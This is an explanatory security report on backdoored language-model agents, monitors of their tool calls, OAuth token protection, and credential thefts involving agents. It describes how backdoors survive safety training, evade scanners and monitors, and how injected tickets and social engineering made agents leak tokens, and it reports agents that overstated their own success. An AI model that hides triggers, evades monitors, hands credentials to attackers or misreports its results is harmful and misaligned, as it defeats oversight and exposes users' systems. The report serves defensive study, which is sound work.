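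Cryptographers have proved that for some kinds of neural network, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient inspection of the weights can detect. Their proofs assume the attacker constructs the weights directly. Khilar cites an argument by Kaneko that poisoned data cannot plant triggers of this kind, because an inspector can in principle reconstruct any trigger that ordinary training can learn. The argument is encouraging in theory, but it doesn't provide a working scanner for a large model.

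### Watching tool calls

A harness can check each tool call before carrying it out, without access to the weights or knowledge of the trigger. Reese and colleagues recommend runtime filtering and continuous monitoring as part of a layered defence. At the example company, a rule might forbid the agent from running scripts from unapproved addresses. This would stop the payload that Hu and colleagues planted, regardless of what triggered it.

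Such rules catch actions that the agent never needs to take, but they are much less useful when the payload resembles the agent's normal work. An agent commits a weakened password check the same way it commits a legitimate fix, so a person or another model has to judge the change itself.

Because attacks are rare, a monitor that makes this kind of judgement can raise far more false alarms than real ones. Suppose the agent makes 10,000 tool calls a day and the monitor wrongly flags one in a thousand. Reviewers would face ten false alarms a day, or 3,650 a year. If the backdoor activated once in that year, reviewers would have to pick out that attack from thousands of false alarms, even if the monitor never missed an attack. Blocking a few dangerous actions outright avoids this problem, but it also stops the agent when it has a good reason to take one of them.

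### Removing a backdoor, or hiding it

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024), a study led by Anthropic, showed that safety training could leave a backdoor in place. The researchers planted behaviours triggered by a date or a marker phrase, then applied several standard kinds of safety training, none of which reliably removed them.

One of these was adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that make a model misbehave and train it to behave well on them. Haselhorst and colleagues note that this can hide the trigger. If the search finds phrases that resemble the trigger but never the trigger itself, the model learns to ignore those phrases but still responds to the trigger. The backdoor then appears to be gone, and it may be harder for a scanner like Microsoft's to find because partial triggers no longer work.

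The models in that study are old, and later experiments had more mixed results. Clean fine-tuning nearly eliminated one of the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted, but reinforcement learning barely affected the one in Boisvert's shopping agent.

Targeted latent adversarial training is meant to remove a planted behaviour without a search for the phrase that triggers it. Developers alter the model's activations directly until it misbehaves, then train it to behave well despite the alteration. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites tests in which this method improved removal even when the trigger was unknown. It concludes that specialised methods can reduce the risk, but that ordinary safety fine-tuning does not dependably remove planted behaviours.

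Other methods locate the backdoor and then edit the model to remove it. When Khilar restored every weight that the scan had examined to its original value, the attack still succeeded 97 per cent of the time, because the scan had found a trace of the trigger but not the mechanism behind it. A small edit built from the recovered text token removed the backdoor, while the alternatives Khilar tried failed. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports a similar result for models that switched language after a trigger. Some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not control the behaviour, and suppressing it required switching off different features.

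Researchers can confirm a removal because they planted the trigger and can try it again. The example company would know only that its tests no longer found anything. Reese and colleagues consider complete removal unsolved because a defender can't be certain that nothing remains. Li and colleagues add that defences designed for one stage of fine-tuning rarely worked against attacks from another, and that their success depended on the model.

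### Retraining from clean data

Going back to weights from before the poisoning, and training again on clean data, avoids the question of whether an edit worked. What this costs depends on when the poison entered. A common estimate of the arithmetic operations needed to train a model is

$$C\approx 6NT$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $T$ the number of text tokens. Take a model with 13 billion parameters and a processor that sustains 400 trillion operations a second and costs $2 an hour. Fine-tuning it again on 10,000 examples of 1,000 text tokens each would take about half an hour. Pretraining it again on 260 billion text tokens, as in the largest runs by Souly and colleagues, would take some 14,000 processor hours and cost about $28,000. On the 15.1 trillion text tokens that the K2 Team used, the cost would be about $1.6 million, not counting staff, failed runs or post-training.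 Larger models cost proportionally more.

A company can afford to repeat its own fine-tuning, but usually not the pretraining of the model it downloaded. Even a developer with the money to repeat pretraining needs a clean corpus, because training on the same web pages would plant the same backdoor again. Cleaning the corpus means finding a few hundred poisoned documents among billions, which is the same problem as filtering them out before the original training.

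### What a signature proves

A valid digital signature shows only that the holder of a particular private key signed a model file and that the file has not changed since. To create one, the publisher runs the file through a hash function, which produces a short digest that changes if anyone alters even one weight. The publisher then signs the digest with the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

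A signature would protect the example company from a tampered copy of the model on a public hub, provided the company had the right public key and nobody had signed the copy with a stolen private key. It would not protect against poison that entered before the model was signed. If an honest developer unknowingly trained on poisoned web pages, the signature on the resulting backdoored model would still be valid. A malicious publisher can also sign a file. The signature does not cover merged or compressed versions of the model, because those are different files.

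A provenance record goes further by listing the base model, datasets and training code behind a file, ideally with a digest for each. If researchers later find that one of those datasets was poisoned, the company can look up whether its model is affected and which earlier version to return to. A digest identifies a dataset but doesn't show that the data is clean. Draganov and colleagues, whose own attack shows why a list of sources would not be enough, recommend combining provenance with checks on the data and audits of the finished model.

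### The attacker's uncertainty

Much of this research arguably assumes that attackers know more than they would in practice. Someone who poisons web pages does not know which model will train on them or what post-training will follow. Hu and colleagues withheld the final conversation format and training recipe from their attacker, and the attack's success varied so much with the trigger that a real attacker could not easily have predicted it. Li and colleagues found that some weight-editing attacks that had worked on older models were much less effective on newer ones.

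Trying to evade detection can weaken or destroy a backdoor. In Khilar's experiments, attackers who filled the layers they had left unchanged with changes from a clean model destroyed their own backdoor in four of eight cases. Haselhorst and colleagues could not train backdoored models to escape their activation comparison without weakening the hidden behaviour. Common words also make poor triggers, because a backdoor damages ordinary performance more when its trigger is close to a lot of the clean data, according to a theoretical result Khilar cites.

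This argument is strongest against an attacker who can only contribute data, although that attacker risks little by failing, since nobody notices a backdoor that never formed. It is much weaker against an attacker who trains and publishes the whole model. That attacker can build a scanner from Microsoft's published description, test the model before release and keep training until it passes. The rules in the example company's own harness are harder to test against, because the attacker does not know them.

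## How access tokens give an agent its authority, and what limits a stolen one

Rules in a harness apply only to requests that pass through it. Someone who copies the agent's access token can bypass those rules by sending requests to the company's repository from another computer. The damage the thief can do depends on what the token permits and what the repository checks before accepting it.

### From a developer's consent to an accepted request

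Suppose the example company's harness uses OAuth to reach the repository through a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server. A separate authorization server logs people in and issues access tokens. The steps below follow Zuplo's *OAuth 2.1 authentication for MCP servers*, which describes the process under the current version of the protocol:

1. The harness sends a request without a credential. The repository's server refuses it and points the harness to the authorization server.
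2. The harness generates a random secret and opens a browser page at the authorization server. It passes along a hash of the secret, the permissions it wants and the address of the repository's server.
3. The developer logs in and approves the request.
4. The authorization server sends a temporary code back to the harness through the browser.
5. The harness sends the code and the original secret directly to the authorization server, which checks the secret against the hash and returns an access token, often with a refresh token.
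6. The harness attaches the access token to each request, and the repository's server checks it.

A thief who intercepts the code on its way through the browser cannot exchange it for an access token without the random secret. But the access token is normally a bearer token, which works for whoever presents it.

When the access token expires, the harness sends the refresh token to the authorization server and gets a new access token without asking the developer again. The refresh token is never sent to the repository's server, so it can leak from fewer places.

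### What the repository's server checks

Let $k$ be the access token, $a$ the requested action, $s$ the server that receives the request and $t$ the current time. A careful server accepts the request only if

$$\text{genuine}(k)\ \wedge\ t<\text{expiry}(k)\ \wedge\ \text{recipient}(k)=s\ \wedge\ a\in\text{scope}(k)\ \wedge\ k\notin\text{revoked}$$

An access token's scope is the list of actions it permits, such as reading code but not changing it. Its audience, OAuth's term for the intended recipient, is the service for which the authorization server issued the token.

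Revocation cancels an access token before it expires, but it does not always work immediately. Many access tokens are signed documents that a service can check quickly by itself, but a service that is not notified of a revocation may keep accepting the token until it expires. Checking the token with the authorization server on every request avoids this but requires an extra message each time.

The company's cloud API key probably has fewer limits. People usually create such keys by hand and paste them into a configuration file. Many never expire and carry broad permissions, although some providers let customers restrict them. A key has no refresh token, so after a theft the company must create a new key and update every program that used the old one.

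Multi-factor login does not stop a thief with a bearer token, because the login happens before the token is issued. The developer enters a code from a phone in step 3, and the access token issued in step 5 is evidence that this login succeeded. Under the condition above, the repository's server checks only the access token, not who sent the request. A service could demand a new login before a risky action, but an agent working overnight would then have to wait until someone was available to log in.

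### What changes when an agent holds the credentials

Conventional programs also hold access tokens, but the Frontier Model Forum notes that OAuth and similar frameworks assume a single authenticated principal (one person or one program with a fixed identity). Agents don't fit this assumption well.

One agent may hold many credentials. The example company's harness already has three, and each new tool may add another. A thief who breaks into the harness can take them all at once.

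The model may also be able to read some of these credentials. Under the previous version of the protocol, Model Context Protocol (2025), tool servers on the user's machine take their credentials from the environment, a set of values that the operating system passes to a program. If the agent's shell tool runs in the same environment, a single command can print the credentials into the prompt, and from there they can end up in a log or a saved note.

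Agents also pass authority to other agents. A coding agent might start a second agent to run tests, and it is easiest to give that agent the same access token. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol write in their roadmap that such a sub-agent should get narrower authority than its parent, and they are still working on a standard way to do this. Researchers know little about how delegation fails in practice. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 studies that attacked agents and published code or data, and found that most of the evidence came from single agents.

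### The confused deputy

An attacker can misuse an agent's authority without stealing a credential. Norm Hardy described the problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), using the example of a compiler on a shared computer. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory that held both its usage statistics and the billing records. Users could tell the compiler where to save its debugging output, and when one user gave it the name of the billing file, the compiler overwrote that file. The user had no permission to do this, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permission.

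In Hardy's analysis, the compiler had both its own authority and the user's, and could not indicate which it was using for a given file. Hardy proposed that users pass the compiler a capability, an unforgeable reference that combines a file's identity with permission to use it. The user could not have supplied a capability for the billing file.

The company's agent is in a similar position when it reads a support ticket. Suppose a customer reports a fault and asks the agent to include a private configuration file in its reply. The agent reads the file with the repository access token, then posts it with its ticket-system credential. Both requests are valid, and neither credential has left the harness. Replacing the credentials afterwards would not help, because the customer never had them.

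Hardy's compiler had a fixed place in its code where a programmer could separate the two kinds of authority. A model has no such place, so the software around it has to separate them. For example, the harness could handle the ticket with an access token that can read only that customer's records.

Confused deputies also occur in the login process. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes a server that connects many agents to another company's service but uses one fixed identity for all of them. After a user approves this identity, the service may save the approval in the user's browser. An attacker can then register a program with the connecting server and trick the user into opening a link. The service finds the earlier approval and skips the consent screen, giving the attacker's program access the user never agreed to. The protocol's rules therefore require the connecting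 server to get the user's consent separately for each program.

### Which theft each protection stops

Giving an access token a short lifetime protects against thieves who are slow to use it. A token that lasts an hour is useless to someone who finds it in last week's log. A short lifetime does much less against software that steals a token and uses it immediately.

Limiting an access token's permissions limits what a thief can do with it. *Security Best Practices* recommends starting with low-risk permissions and requesting more when the agent first needs them. But if a server does not specify which permissions a request needs, clients are supposed to request everything the server lists. If the server lists every permission it has, which the same document calls a common mistake, the resulting access tokens can be very broad.

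The permissions an agent will need are also hard to predict. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, ask how to establish "least privilege" for an agent whose actions may not be fully predictable. The Frontier Model Forum considers it promising to grant permissions for a single task and revoke them afterwards, but notes that this is inconvenient for recurring tasks. For tasks that need no account, some developers offer a "logged out" mode in which the agent has no access to the user's credentials.

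Binding an access token to its intended recipient prevents a service that receives the token from using it at another service. Suppose the company connects its agent to an outside log-analysis tool. The tool's operator receives an access token with every request, and could use it to read the company's code if the repository also accepted that token. A repository that checks the intended recipient will refuse it. The check does not stop a thief who has an access token issued for the repository.

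Binding an access token to a key protects against that theft. The usual method is Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), which the Internet Engineering Task Force published as RFC 9449 in 2023. The harness creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one. The authorization server puts a digest of the public key in the access token. With each request, the harness sends the public key and a signature made with the private key:

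$$\sigma=\mathrm{Sign}_{\text{private}}\big(\text{method},\ \text{address},\ \text{time},\ \text{unique number},\ H(k)\big)$$

DPoP ties an access token to a key pair by including a digest of the public key in the token. The agent signs each request with the private key, and the repository's server checks the signature and compares the public key with the digest. A thief who finds the access token in a log cannot produce a signature for a new request. Someone who captures a whole request could try to send it again, but the signature covers only that request's method and address, and the server can reject old or repeated requests. DPoP fails if the thief also copies the private key, or controls the machine and can have it sign requests.

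Token exchange, defined in RFC 8693, limits what an attacker gains by stealing an access token from a sub-agent or tool. The main agent sends its own access token to the authorization server, requests a narrower one, such as a token that can only read a single repository, and passes the new token to the sub-agent. The new token can also record both the user and the agent acting for them, which helps an investigator later. The authorization server's policy determines how much narrower the new token is, and the exchange does not protect the original token.

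A credential broker, a separate program that holds the agent's credentials, protects them from theft through the model. The agent sends the broker a request for an action, and the broker checks it against its rules, attaches the credential and passes the request on. If an attacker injects an instruction to print every secret, the agent has none to print, provided its tools cannot read the broker's files or memory. Project Navi LLC proposed a design of this kind to NIST for software-development agents, with an untrusted agent, a hardened broker and a privileged program that carries out approved actions, each in its own container. As a company's proposal, it is not evidence of how well brokers work in practice. Keeping the credentials in one place makes the broker a more valuable target.

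### If copying the code takes five minutes

Suppose a thief needs $d=5$ minutes to copy the company's code, and steals a one-hour bearer token at a random point in its life. If $L$ is its lifetime and $w$ the delay before the thief uses it, the chance of finishing in time is

$$P=\max\left(0,\ 1-\frac{w+d}{L}\right)$$

A thief who starts using a stolen access token immediately has a 92 per cent chance of copying all the files before it expires. A half-hour delay reduces this to 42 per cent. Cutting the token's lifetime to ten minutes reduces the chance to 50 per cent even if the thief starts immediately, and cutting it to five minutes prevents a complete copy. The thief could still take the most valuable files first, or steal another token when the first expires.

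A refresh token is more useful to a thief than an access token because the thief can exchange it for new access tokens until it expires or someone revokes it. Some authorization servers also require the harness to prove its identity with a separate secret before they accept a refresh token, so the thief would need that secret too. A program installed on a developer's laptop usually cannot keep such a secret, so the usual protection is rotation, in which the authorization server replaces the refresh token and cancels the old one each time the harness uses it. If the thief and the harness both try to use the same refresh token, the server detects the second attempt and revokes the replacement.

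Refresh token rotation will probably detect this theft too late. If the harness refreshes once an hour, a thief who uses the stolen refresh token immediately has an average of 30 minutes before the harness presents the same token and reveals the theft. If the agent is idle from 6 p.m. on Friday until 9 a.m. on Monday, the thief may have 63 hours.

| What the thief copies | How long it works | Can the thief copy the code? |
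|---|---|---|
| One-hour bearer token | 30 minutes on average | Yes, in 92 per cent of immediate thefts |
| Refresh token without rotation | Until it expires or someone revokes it | Yes, and can return for later changes |
| Refresh token with rotation | Until the harness next refreshes, or longer if the repository doesn't check for revocation | Usually, but the theft is likely to come to light |
| Key-bound access token alone | It doesn't | No |
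| Key-bound access token and its private key | 30 minutes on average | Yes, in 92 per cent of immediate thefts |

A thief who controls the harness's machine for five minutes can also use a key-bound access token to copy the code, even if special hardware prevents anyone from copying the private key. The thief only needs the machine to sign the requests with that key.

### What the Model Context Protocol requires

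The current version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) dates from 28 July 2026. Its *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires the harness to state which server it wants an access token for, and requires that server to reject any token not issued for it. Authorization servers should issue short-lived access tokens, and must rotate refresh tokens for programs that cannot store a secret securely.

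The rules also forbid a tool server from forwarding the access token it receives from an agent. If the tool server needs data from another company's service, it must get a separate access token for that service. Otherwise the service could log the request as coming from the wrong program, and the tool server's limits on its users might not work.

An agent may log in through many authorization servers, and a malicious server could try to trick the harness into sending it a code or access token from an honest one. The current version counters this by having the harness check which server issued each login response. A related change in the Model Context Protocol (2026) forbids clients from using credentials from one authorization server with another.

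These rules protect only servers that use them, and authorization is still optional in MCP. Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, warns that older servers may not have kept up. According to Mittelstand Cafe's *MCP-Spezifikation 2026-07-28*, a May 2026 study by researchers at Fudan University identified 7,973 reachable remote servers, of which 3,233, or about 41 per cent, had no authentication and let anyone use their tools. Some of these may be public on purpose. But the researchers also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in every one. The flaws in 96.6 per cent of them involved a method for automatically registering unknown programs, which the July version has since marked for removal.

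In *The New MCP Roadmap*, Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026) list DPoP, which binds access tokens to keys, as unfinished work in the protocol. They acknowledge that the present system assumes a person will approve access in a browser. This suits a developer at a desk better than a cloud agent working for someone who is away, so such agents often rely on pasted API keys and long-lived refresh tokens. In *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP*, Delimarsky and Soria Parra (2026) give 30 March 2027 as the target for the protocol's next version.

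### NIST's work on agent identity

NIST wants to give agents their own identities, so that a service can tell an agent from the person it works for. In a February 2026 concept paper, Booth and colleagues proposed a project to test how existing standards could do this. Besides OAuth, they are considering SPIFFE, a system that gives running programs cryptographic identities and could replace some pasted keys. The project would start with agents inside organisations and cover agents from untrusted outside sources later.

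In August, NIST published a post on the subject (Fisher, 2026, *Back to the Future*). A Japanese summary from @IT, *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, reports that NIST warned against giving agents a user's own credentials, because it becomes hard to tell whether the person or the agent acted. NIST also raised the problem of long-lived API keys left in plain text in configuration files and logs, and pointed to DPoP as a way to reduce the reuse of stolen access tokens.

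NIST and the US cybersecurity agency CISA finalised more general guidance on protecting access tokens in September. According to Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026), it covers token lifetimes, revocation, logging and the reuse of stolen tokens. It also covers the keys that authorization servers use to sign access tokens. A thief with such a key can forge new tokens, so short lifetimes offer little protection. The guidance is mainly about tokens signed in this way, so most ordinary API keys fall outside its main scope. MeriTalk's *CISA, NIST Finalize Cloud Identity Token Security Guidelines* reports that the final version added some considerations for AI, but only at a high level.

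In October, NIST's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) set out ten principles. According to Biometric Update's summary, *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, every agent should have its own identity that can be traced to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. The system should also keep what an agent may do separate from what it decides to try, and record its actions in a log that the agent cannot change. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet all ten principles. The practical guide is still to come, and *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a conference session on 10 November, still referred to the project as planned.

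### Misuse by the legitimate holder

Apart from narrow scopes, these protections mostly limit who can get an access token and where they can use it. They do not stop the agent it was issued to from misusing it. Suppose a broker holds a five-minute, key-bound access token that gives the company's agent access to a single repository. An instruction injected into a support ticket, or a backdoor in the agent's weights, could still lead the agent to weaken the login code. The repository's server would verify that the access token was genuine and current and the signature correct.

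A person could approve each action, but @IT reports that NIST expects frequent requests to make people approve them without looking, as already happens with login prompts on phones. NIST points to an alternative in which a person approves a "flight plan" beforehand and the system stops the agent if it departs from the plan. This could stop a harmful action unrelated to the task, such as an edit to the login code by an agent repairing a billing fault. Like rules on tool calls, it helps little when the developer has asked for a repair to the login code, because the plan and the access token must then allow changes to that code.

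## How access tokens have been stolen from agent deployments

In most of the thefts that companies disclosed in 2025 and 2026, the thieves took long-lasting secrets that worked for anyone with a copy, so they did not have to get past short lifetimes or key-bound access tokens. They found these secrets at a supplier, through an employee's connected app, on a badly protected website or in public code. Where a credential leaks affects who can notice the theft and who can revoke the credential.

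### From a supplier that holds its customers' tokens

Drift is a chatbot that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Many used OAuth to connect it to Salesforce, the service where they keep sales and support records. Drift's owner, Salesloft, therefore held access tokens for many companies.

Salesloft reported in September 2025 that attackers had access to its GitHub account between March and June, and then took access tokens from the cloud environment that runs Drift. Larsen, Lin and colleagues at Google report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (2025) that the attackers used the tokens from 8 August until at least 18 August to export large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce accounts. Google later said that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected.

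The attackers then searched the exported data for more secrets, including passwords, keys for Amazon Web Services (AWS) and access tokens for the data service Snowflake. Larsen and colleagues believe that this was the main purpose of the campaign. Support records can contain such secrets because customers sometimes paste a password or key into a message when they report a fault. These secrets kept working after Drift's tokens were revoked, until each company found and replaced them.

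Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens on 20 August. At the time, Salesloft believed that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were safe. On 28 August, Google's investigators confirmed that the attackers had also taken tokens for Drift's email connection. The attackers had used these tokens on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google revoked the email tokens and advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as compromised.

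The attackers had access for ten days, which suggests that they also had refresh tokens or that the access tokens lasted a long time. The theft did not involve the model behind the chatbot and would have worked just as well against a supplier of appointment software.

A company can sometimes revoke stolen OAuth tokens for all its customers, as Salesloft did, but this is much harder with API keys. After a breach at Composio, a supplier that connects agents to other services, the agent company Hyperagent told its users in *Composio Security Incident* that neither company could invalidate API keys users had entered by hand. Each user had to revoke the old key at each service and create a new one.

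### Through an employee's AI tool

Vercel, a web hosting company, disclosed a breach on 19 April 2026. According to Vercel (2026), the breach began at Context.ai, a small company whose AI tool one Vercel employee used. An attacker compromised the tool's OAuth connection to Google Workspace and used it to take over the employee's work Google account, and then the employee's Vercel account. From there the attacker reached an internal environment and decrypted some customers' environment variables, the settings a program reads when it runs.

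Vercel describes the stolen variables as "non-sensitive" because customers had not marked them as sensitive, a setting that prevented anyone from reading a variable back later. The unmarked variables could still contain API keys, database passwords and signing keys, which Vercel told customers to replace first. It also warned that deleting a project would not be enough, because the secrets in it might still give access to other systems.

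The employee had presumably approved the app's access on a consent screen, but Vercel has not specified which permissions the app had, how the attacker used them to take over the whole account, or how long the attacker had access before anyone noticed. Vercel considers the attacker highly sophisticated because the attack was fast and showed detailed knowledge of Vercel's products. The company has some reason to describe the attacker this way, having just lost its customers' secrets. Speed is also weaker evidence of skill than it used to be, given the automated attacks later in the year.

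A wider search of Vercel's logs found a small number of additional victims, as well as some compromised accounts that seemed unrelated to the April breach. Working with GitHub, Microsoft and others, Vercel confirmed that nobody had tampered with the software packages it publishes, so the theft did not spread to people who install them. Vercel closed the incident on 16 October, almost six months after the disclosure. It says the compromise of Context.ai's app may have affected hundreds of users at many other organisations.

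The AI tool was useful to the attacker because it had access to an employee's account, as a calendar or note-taking app might. As with Drift, the attacker did not need to deceive a model.

### From an agent left open to the internet

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lost an API key in March 2026 in an incident that involved an agent. METR (2026) explained in an update on 31 August that one of its researchers was running agents on a personal rented server, behind a web page that was supposed to require a Google login. The app, which the researcher had built largely with AI-generated code, had a fault that silently disabled the login check and left the agents open to anyone on the internet for several days.

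METR suspects that the attacker found the page by searching public lists of new websites for names related to language models or agents. The attacker asked an agent for its API key, and the agent revealed it. The attacker also added a login key to the server to get back in later. Over the next three weeks, the attacker used the API key to run publicly available models, consuming credits worth about $600,000, or $29,000 a day. Infosecurity Magazine points out that this is the credits' commercial value and not a direct loss, since the model's developer had given them to METR for free.

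Spending on this scale went unnoticed for three weeks partly because METR's evaluations also use a great deal of computing power. Its staff were used to seeing large numbers of usage-limit errors, many of them spurious, and not everyone could see on the internal dashboard which requests had hit a limit. METR received no bill because the credits were free, and it could not set a spending limit on this kind of key.

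The damage would have been worse if the researcher had held a more powerful key. METR keeps separate credentials for unreleased models, for models without their usual safeguards, and for models' hidden reasoning. This researcher had none of them, so the attacker got only the access any paying customer could buy. Once METR traced the usage to the server, it revoked all the researcher's access and replaced every credential on it. An outside security firm found no sign that the attacker had taken anything else.

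METR does not specify how the attacker added a login key to the server. If the attacker did it without the agent, they could presumably have searched the server's files for the API key too, and asking the agent for it may just have been convenient. If the agent added the login key, the attacker may have needed no access to the server except through the agent.

In May, METR received a tip that hackers were targeting it, possibly to get access to advanced models. The attackers used agents extensively to look for weaknesses, tried stolen passwords and attempted to obtain OAuth tokens. METR found no evidence that they reached any non-public data.

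### From public code

People were stealing access to models well before agents could help them do it. The security company Permiso investigated thefts in which the victims could not tell what the thieves were asking the models, because AWS did not record prompts and answers by default. So in 2024, Permiso deliberately leaked one of its own AWS keys on GitHub and recorded what happened. According to Krebs on Security's *A Single Cloud Compromise Can Feed an Army of AI Sex Bots* (2024), someone began using the key within minutes to run a sexual role-play service, which made more than 75,000 successful requests to models in two days.

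By autumn 2026, attackers had agents that could find a leaked credential and work out how to use it. Many ran on ARTEX, an open-source framework for penetration testing, which means attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses. A developer known as Autumn-27 published it on 26 July 2026, and attackers adopted it within weeks, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026). The operator sets an objective. According to Cybersecurity360's *Artex*, one agent then breaks it into goals, another assigns short tasks, and worker agents carry them out using a command line and common security tools. Microsoft found that the framework introduced no new attack techniques.

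In Microsoft's best-known case, which took five minutes, an agent searched public code on GitHub and found a secret belonging to an application. It used the secret to log in to Microsoft's cloud as that application and began taking data from Azure Key Vault, a service where companies store secrets. Some requests failed at first because they used the wrong version of the service's interface. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* (2026) reports that the agent succeeded with the right version about 28 seconds later.

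Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) points out that the five-minute figure comes from this one case and is not an average. It also reports that Microsoft treats the failed and corrected requests as signs of adaptive behaviour, a more cautious claim than saying no human helped. Accounts differ on whether the agent used ARTEX. Help Net Security includes the case in an ARTEX campaign, but Cybersecurity360 says Microsoft attributed it only to agentic software in general.

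GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for finding leaked secrets, tested how well ARTEX searches code. It hid nine credentials in a simulated repository and used a version of the framework with no dedicated secret scanner. The agent found eight of the nine in every run in which it investigated the repository. It began looking within 13 seconds, even when the prompt asked only for a general security review. It also recovered an AWS key that a developer had deleted in the change after it was added, because the repository's history still contained it.

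The model in this test refused to use the credentials it found, but attackers can choose a different model. The security company Check Point found ten ARTEX installations whose databases were open to the internet, which let it read the operators' instructions. According to IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026), one operator switched to more permissive Chinese models after refusals from Anthropic's Opus 5.5.

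A faster search matters most to companies that revoke leaked secrets quickly, and many do not. GitGuardian, which has a commercial interest in such figures, reports that about 64 per cent of the valid secrets it found in 2022 still worked four years later. A thief could find secrets that last this long even with a slow search. GitGuardian's main advice, which Microsoft shares, is to revoke any secret that appears in public code without waiting for evidence of misuse. This is sensible whatever the exact percentage. Microsoft also recommends managed identities, which let an application prove its identity without a stored secret that could end up in its code.

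### From exposed model gateways

An agent needs many model requests to carry out an attack, and those requests cost money. Amazon discovered a campaign that used stolen keys to make them. CJ Moses of Amazon reports that from 3 October to 5 November 2026, the company's network of decoy systems captured requests from ARTEX agents, including the agents' working memory. The decoys imitated services that provide access to language models. The attackers had apparently mistaken them for free access and were sending them their agents' prompts.

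Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* describes a cycle found in the records. Agents looked for AI applications exposed to the internet, extracted their API keys and checked that the keys worked. They added the working keys to a shared pool, which they used to pay for the model requests needed to find more keys. Many of the targets were gateways such as LiteLLM, which route a company's requests to model providers. A gateway may hold keys for several providers, so one insecure installation can expose all of them.

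The $600,000 in credits that METR lost through one key is probably far more than attackers would need to run a campaign like one that Check Point studied, in which agents exchanged 400,791 messages while pursuing 292 objectives. The credits would cover about $1.50 per message, and most of the operators that Check Point observed used DeepSeek's low-cost Flash models. The campaign aimed to steal cryptocurrency but earned its operator nothing. Its agents sometimes took a successful reply from a server to mean that they had stolen the money.

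The same tendency to overstate success weakens Amazon's evidence, which comes largely from the agents' own records of their work. The records list hundreds of targets, but Amazon stressed that the attackers had not necessarily breached every one. The dates cover only the period when the decoys were capturing requests, so the campaign may have started earlier or continued afterwards. Amazon has "moderate confidence" that groups linked to China were responsible.

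Google found a similar trade in stolen credentials. Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* describes one attacker from Google's September 2026 findings who used an AI coding chatbot and a group of agents to plan, build and run a campaign in less than six hours, compromising thousands of credentials. The agents worked from inside a victim's cloud account, so their requests came from legitimate addresses, which makes it harder to block an attack by its origin.

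Google found a dashboard for managing more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including API keys for AI services, on a separate server that its owner had left exposed. The count does not measure how many secrets still worked or how many companies had lost them. Google also reports that attackers have begun to search the configuration files of AI development tools. The average asking price of a stolen AI account more than doubled in 2026, according to Google. Sellers may not have received those prices, but the rise fits Google's finding that more buyers were looking for such accounts.

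### ConnectWise: a stolen credential meets an automated attacker

The attack on ConnectWise in October had the reach of the Drift theft and the speed of agents. ConnectWise sells software to companies that manage other businesses' computer systems. Storm-0940, a group that Microsoft describes as aligned with the Chinese state, obtained credentials for several of ConnectWise's cloud applications, though nobody has reported how. ConnectWise's customers had already given these applications access to their Microsoft accounts, so the attackers could log in as the applications without a user's password.

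Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* reports that the group's agents made more than 151,000 attempts to guess passwords for 327 accounts and failed every time. But with four of the stolen application credentials, they logged in more than 200 times in under four minutes.

The most widely quoted figure, 2,250 organisations, is easy to misread. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* reports that the FBI described the attack as giving access to more than 2,250 customer organisations, but Microsoft's figure refers to attempted logins. The security company Huntress counted almost 1,000 organisations with login activity from the attackers' address, and the attackers got into more than 300 of them. Huntress also saw them go through organisations in sorted order, a few seconds apart, which suggested an ordinary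 script working through a list. Agents may have chosen and directed this step, but it required little judgement.

Infosecurity Magazine reports that ConnectWise noticed suspicious activity on 15 October and discovered two days later that its applications had been misused. It took several services offline. By then the attackers had already created new credentials inside customers' accounts, and Huntress found that some of these would not expire until 2028. Replacing ConnectWise's own credentials would leave the new ones in place, so each affected customer had to search for them separately.

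In other attacks, the credentials came from more ordinary sources. The security company Arctic Wolf saw attackers use AntiFox, a tool built from ARTEX's code, to search hacked web servers for passwords and to explore AWS accounts with valid keys they already had. Amazon replied that AWS "operated as designed", according to TechRadar's *AntiFox AI agents hijacked by hackers to carry out theft*. In most of these thefts, the services also worked as designed, because the credentials were valid.

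### From the agent itself

Okta, a company that sells identity management, tested whether an attacker could get a secret out of an agent more cautious than METR's. IT Brew's *How Okta exposed open source AI agents’ security flaws* describes the test, which used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people control through messaging apps. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and had full access to a computer, including its stored passwords. The researchers played an attacker who had taken over the user's Telegram account.

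Researchers first persuaded an agent that its user understood the risks, and it displayed an OAuth token on the computer's screen. The attacker could not see the screen through Telegram, so the researchers reset the agent, which wiped its knowledge of what it had just done. They then asked the agent for a screenshot, which exposed the token to the attacker.

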